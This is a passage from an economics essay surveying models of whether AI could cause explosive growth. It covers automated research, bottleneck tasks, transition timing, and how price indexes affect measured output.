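The economist Robin Hanson built an early model of this kind in 2001. In it, machines can do human work from the start, but firms use them only once they become cheaper than workers. Hanson assumed that the productivity of capital doubles every two years, a cautious version of the trend in computer chips. Trammell and Korinek report that growth in his model rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent.

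That result passes both a tenfold threshold and a 30 percent threshold, but passing the second depends heavily on the assumed speed of progress. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version of the model, growth is proportional to the rate at which capital improves, both before and after machines replace workers. If the same held for Hanson's figures, a doubling every four years would give growth of about 2.15 percent before and 22.5 percent after. Growth would still rise by the same multiple, but it would no longer reach 30 percent.

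How much growth rises also depends on which machines improve. Suppose equipment receives 30 percent of income, labor 65 percent and land 5 percent. In the simplified version, growth rises about 44-fold if technology improves both ordinary equipment and the robots that replace workers, but 14-fold if it improves only the ordinary equipment.

### Automating research alone

AI might also automate research while people still do most other work. Trammell and Korinek study this case with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which new ideas get harder to find and lasting growth needs ever more research effort. The key parameter is the return to research, which is the percentage by which technology eventually advances for each 1 percent increase in research effort.

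Trammell and Korinek take a value of about one-third from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent. If the number of researchers grows in line with the population, output per person grows at a third of the rate of population growth:

**growth per person = population growth / 3**

If AI automates research, effort grows with the stock of capital instead of the number of people. Capital grows in line with total output, which is population growth plus growth per person. This gives

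**growth per person = (population growth + growth per person) / 3**

and therefore

**growth per person = population growth / 2**

Automating all research raises long-run growth in output per person from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent. This is a lasting growth effect, but only a 1.5-fold increase. Actual growth in rich countries has been much faster than a third of population growth, partly because a rising share of people work in research, and that share cannot rise forever. If the population stops growing, long-run growth is zero with or without automated research. AI could still bring a period of faster growth as more capital goes into research, but the increase would not last.

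These results are sensitive to the return to research, r, because automation multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − r). Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that puts r at about three-fifths, after allowing for a fall in average ability as more people became researchers. AI would avoid that fall, because developers can run many copies of the best system. With r at three-fifths, growth would rise 2.5-fold. A tenfold rise would require an r of 0.9. If r is 1 or more, growth increases without limit.

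For some individual fields, Trammell and Korinek report estimates above 1, including about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for the efficiency of AI software, though the semiconductor figure assumes that chip research gained nothing from advances in other industries. If automated research needed only software and chips, growth could explode even though the estimate for the whole economy is only one-third. But research may also need information that comes only from ordinary economic activity, such as what workers learn on the job, in which case a lack of data could slow research even with a huge number of AI researchers.

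In other models, automated research barely affects long-run growth. Some experiments have to follow one another, so adding more researchers may speed up progress only up to a point. Inventions may also replace each other so fast that inventors have too little time to profit from them. Firms would then invest less in research, and growth could even fall.

The effect also depends on how AI helps researchers, so the claim that AI will help scientists is compatible with almost any symbol in the table. In a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, new ideas are combinations of old ones. If AI raises researchers' productivity once, it has a level effect. If AI keeps improving and their productivity keeps rising as a result, it has a growth effect. If AI makes researchers permanently better at finding the useful combinations among a growing number of possible ones, the result is a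 Type II explosion.

### Feedback loops in recent models

The 1.5-fold result assumes that research is a single activity with one average return. Recent models separate AI research from other research and allow each to speed up the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops: advances in one research sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

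In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth then goes to infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. The six years are counted from a point when software research is already fully automated, so they are not a forecast of when explosive growth will happen.

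*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how close AI research is to such a loop today. Its main variable is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of AI capability. The test is an elasticity, the percentage increase in the flow of further improvements when efficiency is 1 percent higher.

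- **Below 1**, improvements fail to keep pace with the level of efficiency, so its growth rate falls and progress fizzles out unless people add more researchers or computing power.
- **At exactly 1**, efficiency grows at a constant rate.
- **Above 1**, the growth rate keeps rising without any extra outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

In their basic model, this elasticity is the sum of two effects. The first is that past progress can make further progress easier or harder. The second is that more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. Suppose that the first effect is 0.3, that 1 percent more efficiency makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that each 1 percent of capability adds 1.2 percent to the flow of improvements. The second effect is then 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so the total is 0.9 and progress fizzles out. If the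 1.2 rises to 1.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this condition holds if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain per point has been 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they see signs that it has been rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. It suggests that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, but does not rule out that it soon will.

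The calibration leaves out the loop through economic output, which they expect to be slower. It therefore does not contradict the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which includes that loop and assumes much more automation. Basil Halperin is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

Economic growth may not accelerate even if AI progress does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help to produce goods and services. Narrow capabilities could improve rapidly while broad ones lag, perhaps because there is too little data on practical work. Neither a rate threshold nor a level threshold for output would detect such an acceleration while it lasted.

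The acceleration could also be a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training an AI system takes two processes that need equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, the other still needs as much as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. The elasticity may be above 1 at the start of such a spurt, but it falls as the unimproved process becomes the bottleneck.

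Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews several of these models, including one from 2025 in which the economist Pascual Restrepo examines work and growth when machines can do most production tasks. Ruan concludes that the output paths in this literature are "radically assumption-sensitive".

### Size and timing

Trammell and Korinek focus on long-run effects and largely leave aside the transition. Their symbols classify the change in long-run growth but give little indication of its size. In the 2025 table, they give a "+" both to automated production with a land constraint and to automated research with weak feedback, although in the examples above the first raises long-run growth about 13-fold and the second 1.5-fold.

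The symbols also don't show when a long-run result would arrive, and some would take a very long time. In the land example, growth eventually rises from 2 percent to 27 percent a year. If people save the same share of output as before and capital does not wear out, capital can grow 13 times as fast only if each unit produces 13 times as much output. But output per unit of capital cannot rise faster than technology, which grows just 1.33 percent a year in this example. The transition would therefore take at least 190 years. If 5 percent of capital wore out each year, it would still take more than a century.

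Growth could pick up much sooner if AI made machines far more productive as soon as it arrived, or if it sped up technology growth. Tripling the saving rate would also help, though the transition would still take about 110 years if capital did not wear out. None of these possibilities follows from the long-run formula. To find when growth would cross a threshold, a forecaster has to choose values for saving, wear, the speed of automation and the starting stock of capital, and calculate output year by year.

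## Whether AI could raise output greatly without lasting faster growth

AI could make the economy many times larger without permanently raising its growth rate. This could happen if tasks that people still have to do limit total output, if a burst of research uses up the ideas that are easiest to find, or if the economy runs short of a natural resource. The size of the increase and the time it takes vary greatly between these cases.

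### Bottleneck tasks

Suppose every house needs one architect's design and one builder's work, and each makes up half the cost. If AI makes designs free but the number of builders stays the same, no extra houses are built. If the architects retrain as builders, the number of houses doubles.

Most tasks are less rigidly linked than those in the house example, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is zero. When σ is between 0 and 1, a plentiful task can partly make up for a scarce one but can never fully replace it.

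Divide the economy's tasks into two groups. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI makes free, Z the output of the remaining bottleneck tasks, and Y total output. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the standard production function is

**Y^ρ = a × X^ρ + b × Z^ρ**

where a and b are the weights of the two groups. In a competitive market, the first term's share of the right-hand side equals the free tasks' share of total cost before AI. Call this cost share s. The second term then equals (1 − s) × Y^ρ.

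Once the first group of tasks is free, firms can use them without limit. Since σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the term a × X^ρ shrinks to zero as X grows. Only the second term remains, so the new output, Y′, satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ. Solving for Y′/Y gives the level multiple with all other inputs fixed:

**J = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))**

In this version, the people and machines that used to do the free tasks sit idle. Suppose instead that they can do the remaining tasks as well as anyone else. They made up a share s of all inputs, so the bottleneck tasks now receive 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs as before. Z rises by that factor, and output rises with it:

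**J = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))**

The table shows how much the results depend on the elasticity and on what happens to the freed inputs.

| Cost share of free tasks (s) | σ = 0.5, inputs stay idle | σ = 0.5, inputs move | σ = 0.3, inputs stay idle | σ = 0.3, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
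| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, meeting a tenfold output threshold requires AI to make 90 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by cost, free when the inputs released from those tasks stay idle. If those inputs move to the remaining tasks, the required share is 68 percent. At an elasticity of 0.3, the shares are 99.5 and 80 percent.

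The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links". Their preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), uses the first formula to estimate how much even perfect AI would add to output. Software accounts for about 2 percent of gross domestic product in the United States. If AI made software free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

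They also consider AI that does everything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labor receives about two-thirds of gross domestic product, and they assume half of this pays for such work, so s is one-third. The formula gives a gain of 19 percent (they report 18) at an elasticity of 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75.

These figures assume that the displaced workers do no other work. If they could all do the remaining jobs equally well, the gain at 0.3 would be 78 percent instead of 19. Retraining takes years, and some workers would be less good at their new jobs, so 19 percent is a better guide to the immediate effect, and 78 percent is roughly the upper limit with retraining. Neither figure includes the extra machines that people would buy with their higher incomes.

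Jones (2026) makes a similar argument for a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He thinks growth may well accelerate, but that the large gains will not come until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, describes one of the essay's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up 50 percent of economic inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. The post does not give the elasticity, but with other inputs fixed, the formula produces 19 percent only if the elasticity is about 0.2, which makes tasks even harder to substitute than in the draft with Tonetti.

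Computers offer some evidence that the elasticity is below 1. If it is, people spend a smaller share of their income on something as it becomes more plentiful. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) pointed out that the share of gross domestic product paid to computers fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent over 25 years, even as computers spread everywhere. But the share had risen during the 1990s, so new uses can outweigh falling prices for a while.

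Jones and Tonetti also look for weak links in American economic history. They estimate that if machines had never taken over any new tasks after 1950, private businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023, however much the existing machines improved. The estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement," in which they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over by each date. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

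A permanent bottleneck could even leave growth slower than it was before AI. Jones and Tonetti describe a future in which machines never learn to do 5 percent of tasks, which might include running a kindergarten or caring for a patient with dementia. If AI makes the other 95 percent free, output rises 3.6-fold, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 and other inputs held fixed. After that, output per person can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If output per person without AI kept growing at 2 percent a year, it would catch up after about 87 years. It is doubtful that growth would stay that fast without AI, because in their account most past growth came from automation.

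The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox. They acknowledge that some tasks, such as repairing a computer, did not always exist. They report that a version in which new products need new tasks gives many of the same predictions, but they leave a full treatment to future research. The assumption matters because people might switch to new products that avoid a bottleneck, and output would then rise further than the formula suggests.

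### A one-time rise in research effort

AI could also cause a single burst of discoveries. This could happen if it supplied a thousand digital researchers for every human one, and total research effort then went back to growing at its old rate. With the automated research in the previous section, effort instead keeps growing with the economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a common equation for how research improves technology, A:

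**growth rate of A = c × effort^λ / A^β**

Here c is a constant. The parameter λ measures the returns to research effort, and is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is higher, each advance in technology slows the next one more.

Technology (A) can grow at a steady rate only if research effort^λ rises as fast as A^β. In the long run, A is therefore proportional to effort^(λ/β), so multiplying effort by m eventually multiplies A by m^(λ/β). Jones and Tonetti use a λ of 1 and a β of 3, so a thousandfold rise in effort eventually raises technology to ten times the level it would otherwise have reached, while a doubling raises it by only 26 percent.

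To find the path to the new level, multiply both sides of the equation by A^β. This shows that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to effort^λ, and these amounts can be added up over time. If effort jumps m-fold today and otherwise grows at a rate n, technology after t years, divided by its level today, is

**[1 + m^λ × (e^(λnt) − 1)]^(1/β)**

where e is about 2.718. Without a jump, m is 1 and the expression becomes e^(λnt/β), which is steady growth at a rate of λn/β. The next table assumes a thousandfold jump and an n of 3 percent, so technology on the baseline path grows by about 1 percent a year in both columns.

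| | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology growth in the first year | 216% | 30% |
| Average yearly growth, first ten years | 22% | 13% |
| Average yearly growth, next ten years | 3% | 5% |
| Multiple of the baseline after 10 years | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Multiple of the baseline after 50 years | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Eventual multiple of the baseline | 10 | 10 |

Both columns end at the same level because λ/β is one-third in each. They differ greatly in the first year because, with a λ of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in effort initially produces only about 32 times as many discoveries. A forecaster who knows only the ratio can therefore predict whether technology will eventually reach a level threshold, but not whether its growth will ever reach a rate threshold.

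Output would rise more slowly than technology at first, because firms need time to build new machines. Suppose technology makes workers more productive, capital receives a third of income, and the capital stock doesn't change in the first year. Output then grows that year by 115 percent in the first case and by 19 percent in the second, which is no longer close to 30 percent.

The tenfold gain also requires research effort to stay at a thousand times its baseline path. If effort returned to that path after ten years, with a λ of 1 and a β of 3, technology would be 6.4 times the baseline at that point but only about 2.6 times the baseline ninety years later. The gap would narrow because researchers on the baseline path would eventually make many of the same discoveries.

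### A resource that cannot be replaced

Even if machines do all the work and keep improving, they may need a resource in fixed supply. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed this case in 2019. According to Trammell and Korinek's account of the result, output eventually stops growing if the resource has no good substitute. As machines become more plentiful, the share of income going to the resource's owners also approaches 100 percent.

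The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of the ceiling on output. It assumes that everything except the resource is unlimited, and 1 − s is the resource's share of income. If that share is 5 percent, the ceiling is 20 times current output at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only 3.6 times at 0.3. A small income share therefore doesn't guarantee a high ceiling.

Trammell and Korinek give other reasons to doubt that such a limit will matter soon. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The rare-earth metals in electronics are spread thinly throughout the Earth's crust, so people could keep extracting them if they had enough energy. This suggests that the supply of the most obvious resources is far from fixed. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would take more than thirty years to increase 5,000-fold. An economy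 whose output grew at the same rate would pass a tenfold level threshold long before then.

A fixed ceiling on output could also make the level multiple shrink over time, because the baseline may eventually reach the same ceiling. Suppose no economy can produce more than 100 times current output. An economy with AI, growing at 30 percent a year, reaches that limit in about 18 years, when its output is about 60 times the baseline. The baseline, growing at 3 percent a year, reaches it after about 156 years, and the multiple is then 1. A level threshold for such an economy has to include a date, because AI would bring the same final output forward by more than a century without raising it.

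### When a level effect arrives quickly

A fast enough level effect can itself be explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also make this point in reply to many arguments about bottlenecks, because such bottlenecks limit only how far output can rise.

How quickly the rise has to come depends on its size. With baseline growth of 3 percent, the jump formula gives the longest transition time over which growth can still average 30 percent a year:

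- **9 months** for a multiple of 1.19, the result of automating remote work at an elasticity of 0.3 if the displaced workers stay idle.
- **2.5 years** for a multiple of 1.78, if those workers move to other jobs.
- **5.5 years** for a multiple of 3.6, if AI makes 95 percent of tasks free and the freed inputs stay idle.
- **18 years** for a multiple of 72, if those inputs move.

The reply is therefore weak if AI can do only remote work, since few people expect the whole economy to adopt any technology in nine months. It is much stronger if AI can do nearly everything and people can move into the remaining work.

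Growth may also be fastest at the start and then slow, even if AI keeps improving at the same rate. Suppose that AI affects tasks with half of all costs, the elasticity is 0.5, and the freed inputs stay idle. If productivity in those tasks doubles every year, output rises by 33 percent in the first year, then by 20, 11, 6 and 3 percent, on top of baseline growth. Growth in the first year passes a 30 percent threshold, even though the total gain from AI can never more than double output.

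One reason the transition could be short, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, is that digital workers might be cheap to build. Using computer prices from around 2023 and a rough estimate of the human brain's computation, they put the hardware for one digital worker at about $15,000. At that price, a digital workforce as large as the American one, about 165 million people, would cost roughly $2.5 trillion, less than 4 percent of their $70 trillion figure for the country's capital stock. The estimate assumes AI software that uses computation as efficiently as the brain does, and it leaves out the robots needed for physical work.

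Jones expects a slower transition because firms have to reorganize before they can make full use of a new technology. In his 2025 talk, he noted that electricity and computers took decades to affect the whole economy, partly because firms had to redesign their factories and management. In slides for a May 2026 talk, he added the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race organized by DARPA, the American military research agency.

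Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

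The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are not a forecast. In newer results from Jones's May 2026 slides, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about this work, dates that figure to 2040. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he expects automation sooner than Jones does.

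Disagreements like this one seem to be common among experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### When a temporary gain becomes permanent

A burst of research might also lead to lasting faster growth if it makes robots cheap enough to replace workers. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automated research may not transform the economy on its own, but would speed up a transformation that automated production can cause.

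This could happen in their model of rising wages, where firms build robots only once robots are cheaper than workers. If equipment receives a third of income and labor two-thirds, the average worker earns as much as equipment worth twice the average capital per worker. Firms therefore start to build robots when replacing one worker costs less than twice the average capital per worker.

The figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the United States imply about $424,000 of capital per worker, so the cutoff would be about $850,000. Suppose a robot able to do all of a worker's tasks costs $2 million. If its price stays the same and capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year, firms would start building them in about 43 years. If a burst of research cut the price to $800,000, firms would start at once. Investment could then multiply the machines, which could drive growth even after the burst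 of discoveries had ended.

This reply depends on robots eventually being able to do all essential tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes if machines can take over every task within a finite time, but falls to a low rate if 3 percent of tasks can never be automated. In the second case, a shortage of kindergarten teachers and electricians willing to work alongside machines would matter more for long-run growth than the speed of AI research.

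Between these extremes is a case in which the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero. If AI continues the historical pattern, long-run growth in this case is

**growth per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)**

where Φ measures how strongly new ideas and automation reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 and assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and above 1 it would explode. The economy approaches 19 percent so slowly, however, that this is the same simulation in which growth has reached only 2.5 percent by 2075. A very large growth effect could therefore look for decades like hardly any effect at all.

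### What evidence would show which kind of technology AI is

In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, if AI continues the historical pattern, the paths with full, nearly full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for about 75 years. So output figures alone would not show in time whether a rise in growth was temporary. Baily and colleagues suggest looking at the technology itself, and compare generative AI with the light bulb, the electric dynamo and the microscope.

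If AI is like the light bulb, which raised output but not long-run growth, its contribution to growth should fade as adoption levels off. Early studies of AI at work cannot test this. Baily and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made call center workers 14 percent more productive and helped programmers finish tasks 56 percent faster, but one-time gains of this size would fit any of the three comparisons.

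The dynamo had a longer effect because it led to further inventions. Factories had used belts to carry power from a steam engine to each machine. Electric motors first replaced the belts, and later let firms arrange their factories more flexibly. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light bulb effects. Each improvement raised the level of productivity once, and growth stayed higher as long as new improvements kept arriving. Evidence of a similar effect from AI would be new products and ways of organizing work that firms could not have had without it, together with continued progress in AI itself. A rising number of users would not be enough to show that AI was having this effect.

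To test whether AI makes research more efficient, as the microscope did, Baily and colleagues look at patents, company earnings calls and the topics people ask AI about. These indicators show that researchers use AI, but not how much more it helps them discover. A better test would compare the number of useful discoveries with the total effort behind them, including the cost of computing. Discoveries per unit of effort would have to keep rising to sustain faster growth, because a single improvement would raise growth only temporarily, like the one-time rise in research effort.

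The most useful evidence on the argument about permanent bottlenecks would be a record of which essential tasks still need people and how fast that list is shrinking. Rapid progress on tasks that machines already do would reveal little about the last few percent of essential tasks.

Even clear evidence that AI resembles the dynamo would not show that growth is about to rise. In his 2025 talk, Jones pointed out that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. He suggested that growth might have slowed without them, because ideas keep getting harder to find, and that AI might keep growth at 2 percent for another fifty years. If growth would otherwise have fallen to 1 percent, output per person after those fifty years would be about 64 percent higher than without AI, even though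 growth had stayed at 2 percent throughout.

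## Choosing what to measure: output, consumption or welfare

An economy can meet a threshold on one measure and miss it on another in the same year. Output includes new machines and buildings, while consumption covers only the goods and services that people use. Welfare also includes benefits that people get for free. Output and consumption depend on the prices that statisticians use to add up different goods, and the choice of prices can affect the measured figures more than AI does.

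### When output rises faster than consumption

In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines can build more machines unaided, but consumer goods still need human labor. Suppose half of the machines each build 0.6 new machines a year, and the other half help people make consumer goods. The number of machines then grows by 30 percent a year, ignoring wear.

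How much consumption rises depends on how easily machines can replace labor in making consumer goods. The table shows the economy after ten years, assuming no growth in the number or productivity of workers, and that a third of the income from making consumer goods initially goes to machines. Output combines new machines and consumer goods, weighting each by its share of spending in that year.

| Multiple of starting value after ten years | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
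|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Output | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Consumption | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With an elasticity of 1, output grows by about 14 percent a year and consumption by about 9 percent. Output would meet a threshold of three times the starting value, but consumption would not. With an elasticity of 0.5, labor is a bottleneck, and consumption cannot rise by more than half, however many machines there are. Output can at most double, because machines become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them.

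Trammell and Korinek compare the first case to recent decades, in which manufacturing came to rely more on machines while services still needed people. But they treat this case as an exception. They expect machines that can drive rapid growth to replace labor in making consumer goods too, which would make consumption surge as well.

Output can also grow faster than consumption simply because people invest a larger share of it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which people consume 76 and invest 24. After five years of 8.4 percent annual growth, it produces 150 units, but people now invest half of them, so consumption has fallen slightly, to 75.

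AI could raise investment because machines that can replace workers offer a higher return, and because automation moves income toward owners of capital, who tend to save more than wage earners do. In a model by Korinek and Stiglitz that Trammell and Korinek summarize, people start saving only once machines are productive enough to make saving worthwhile, so consumption dips just as growth begins. Consumption recovers later, since people invest in order to consume more in the future. The economy would therefore reach a consumption threshold for transformation later than an output threshold.

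Wages could also lag behind output. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output growth that exceeds the growth of labor income, and warns that the economy could look healthy while most people's spending power falls. The paper also notes that if AI makes goods cheaper, the same wage buys more, which would offset some of this effect. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly firms pass on lower costs and how much people spend on the goods that AI makes cheaper.

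### Old prices, new prices and chained indexes

To add computers to haircuts, statisticians must value both in money, and their relative prices keep changing. Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on computing and 90 percent on everything else. Over twenty years, the price of computing falls to a thousandth of its starting level and people use 100 times as much of it, while the price and quantity of everything else stay the same.

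- **At the old prices**, spending starts at 10 + 90 = 100. The new quantities would cost 1,000 + 90 = 1,090, so output has risen 10.9-fold.
- **At the new prices**, the original computing would have cost only 0.01, for a total of 90.01. The new quantities cost 1 + 90 = 91, so output has risen by 1.1 percent.
- **With a chained index**, which updates the prices every year, output has risen by about 21 percent.

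The United States has used a chained index since 1996. As Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, explains, statisticians calculate each year's growth twice, at last year's prices and at this year's prices, and then take the geometric mean:

**yearly growth factor = √(growth factor at last year's prices × growth factor at this year's prices)**

They then multiply the yearly factors to get the change over a longer period. In effect, each good's growth counts in proportion to its share of spending at the time. In the example, computing grows by 26 percent every year, but its share of spending falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent, so it adds 2.2 percentage points to growth in the first year and only 0.3 in the last.

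The choice of prices matters much less for one year's growth than for a level multiple over a long period. In the first year, output grows by 2.6 percent at the previous year's prices and by 1.9 percent at the current year's, a small gap because prices have had little time to change. Over twenty years, output rises by 990 percent at the starting prices and by 1.1 percent at the final prices. Someone who sets a tenfold level threshold could therefore decide whether output reaches it by choosing which prices to use.

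A rate threshold avoids this problem only if the prices are recent. In the last year of the example, output grows by 23 percent at the original prices. Whelan found a similar effect in actual American data. The economy grew by 4.5 percent in 1998 at 1995 prices and by 18.8 percent at 1980 prices. At 1970 prices it grew by 37.4 percent, which would count as explosive growth.

The drawback of a chained index is that its parts do not add up to the whole. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* illustrates this with an economy that makes only computers and oranges. This is a problem for anyone who estimates the baseline path by subtracting AI's real output from total real output. Whelan shows that subtracting computers this way cuts US growth in 1996–98 from 3.8 to 2.1 percent a year, which greatly exaggerates computers' contribution to growth.

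The same mistake with AI would be much larger. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by 94 percent a year. They calculate that the AI sector's contribution to the American economy ("AI GDP") grew by about 145 percent in 2025 in current dollars, but by about 2,660 percent after adjusting for quality. In 2023 dollars, the sector grew from $42 billion to $31 trillion in two years, which is roughly the size of the whole American economy, so subtracting it from real output would leave almost nothing.

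Korinek and McKelvey base their quality adjustment on benchmark scores and acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which also builds a price index for AI services, reports its index under three ways of handling error in measuring capability. If all the quality improvements that Korinek and McKelvey measure passed directly into final output, they would add 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The two economists treat these figures as an upper bound, which would still leave growth far below 30 percent.

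### Whether people spend more on what becomes cheap

In the computing example, people spent less on computing as it became cheaper. If they had spent more on it, its growth would have counted for more each year. The economist William Nordhaus built a model of this "demand side" of growth, which Trammell and Korinek summarize in the 2023 version of their review.

The model has one input, capital, which can make either ordinary goods or computer-produced goods. Suppose capital grows by 2 percent a year, and the number of computer-produced goods each unit of capital can make grows by 20 percent a year. Long-run growth in consumption then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods. The figures below come from adding growth rates, which is a close approximation.

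| Elasticity between the two kinds of goods | Growth at starting-year prices | Growth with a chained index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 2% |
| 1, with 10% of spending on computer-produced goods | 22% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 22% |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the share of spending on computer-produced goods shrinks toward zero, so growth measured with a chained index falls back to 2 percent. If the elasticity is 1.5, people eventually spend nearly everything on computer-produced goods, and consumption grows as fast as the output of those goods.

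AI could therefore raise growth without changing how firms combine machines and labor, if it made computer-produced goods better substitutes for other things. For example, parents might consider an AI tutor as good as a human one. Trammell and Korinek's main version uses starting-year prices, and they point out that substitutability matters even more when prices are updated, as the last column shows.

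Nordhaus also proposed testing whether this process is under way by checking whether people are spending a rising share of their income on computer-produced goods. He concluded that the evidence was, on balance, against it. His paper appeared in 2021, before generative AI came into wide use, so the test is worth repeating with newer data.

### New goods can slow measured growth

AI may also lead to goods that do not exist today. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an example in which such goods slow GDP growth even though AI has automated all production.

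At first the economy makes only one good, and output grows by 2 percent a year. Full automation then raises productivity growth to 30 percent and makes a second good possible. People soon have enough of the first good, so they put all the extra production into the second. After 14 years they spend 1/67 of their income on the first good and the rest on the second. From then on, production of the first good doubles every year while productivity in making the second stops improving. Because the first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, its 100 percent growth raises output by about 1.5 percent a year.

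Without the second good, measured growth would have reached 100 percent a year, but people would have been worse off. In this example, output rises about 67-fold during the 14 years of fast growth, so the economy passes a tenfold output threshold before growth falls below its old rate.

Jess Riedel replied in the comments that this is a form of the familiar bottleneck argument, and that the result comes from the assumed tastes, not from automation or new products. He expects AI that matches human abilities to bring rapid growth as long as some people want things with no natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies. Trammell himself does not think the example is a strong reason to expect slow growth.

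Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, identifies a deeper problem for level thresholds, which is that measured real output can differ between economies that produce the same things. He imagines an economy that produces only food, growing at 5 percent a year, until someone invents string quartets, whose output grows at 1 percent. As spending shifts toward quartets, measured growth falls toward 1 percent. If the quartets later disappear, people have exactly as much food as if quartets had never existed, but measured real output is lower.

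Real output therefore depends on the route an economy took as well as on what it now produces, unless everyone has the same tastes and rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. The computing example meets this condition, so the gain of 21 percent would be the same by any route. In actual economies, poor people spend a larger share of their income on food, so the route affects the result.

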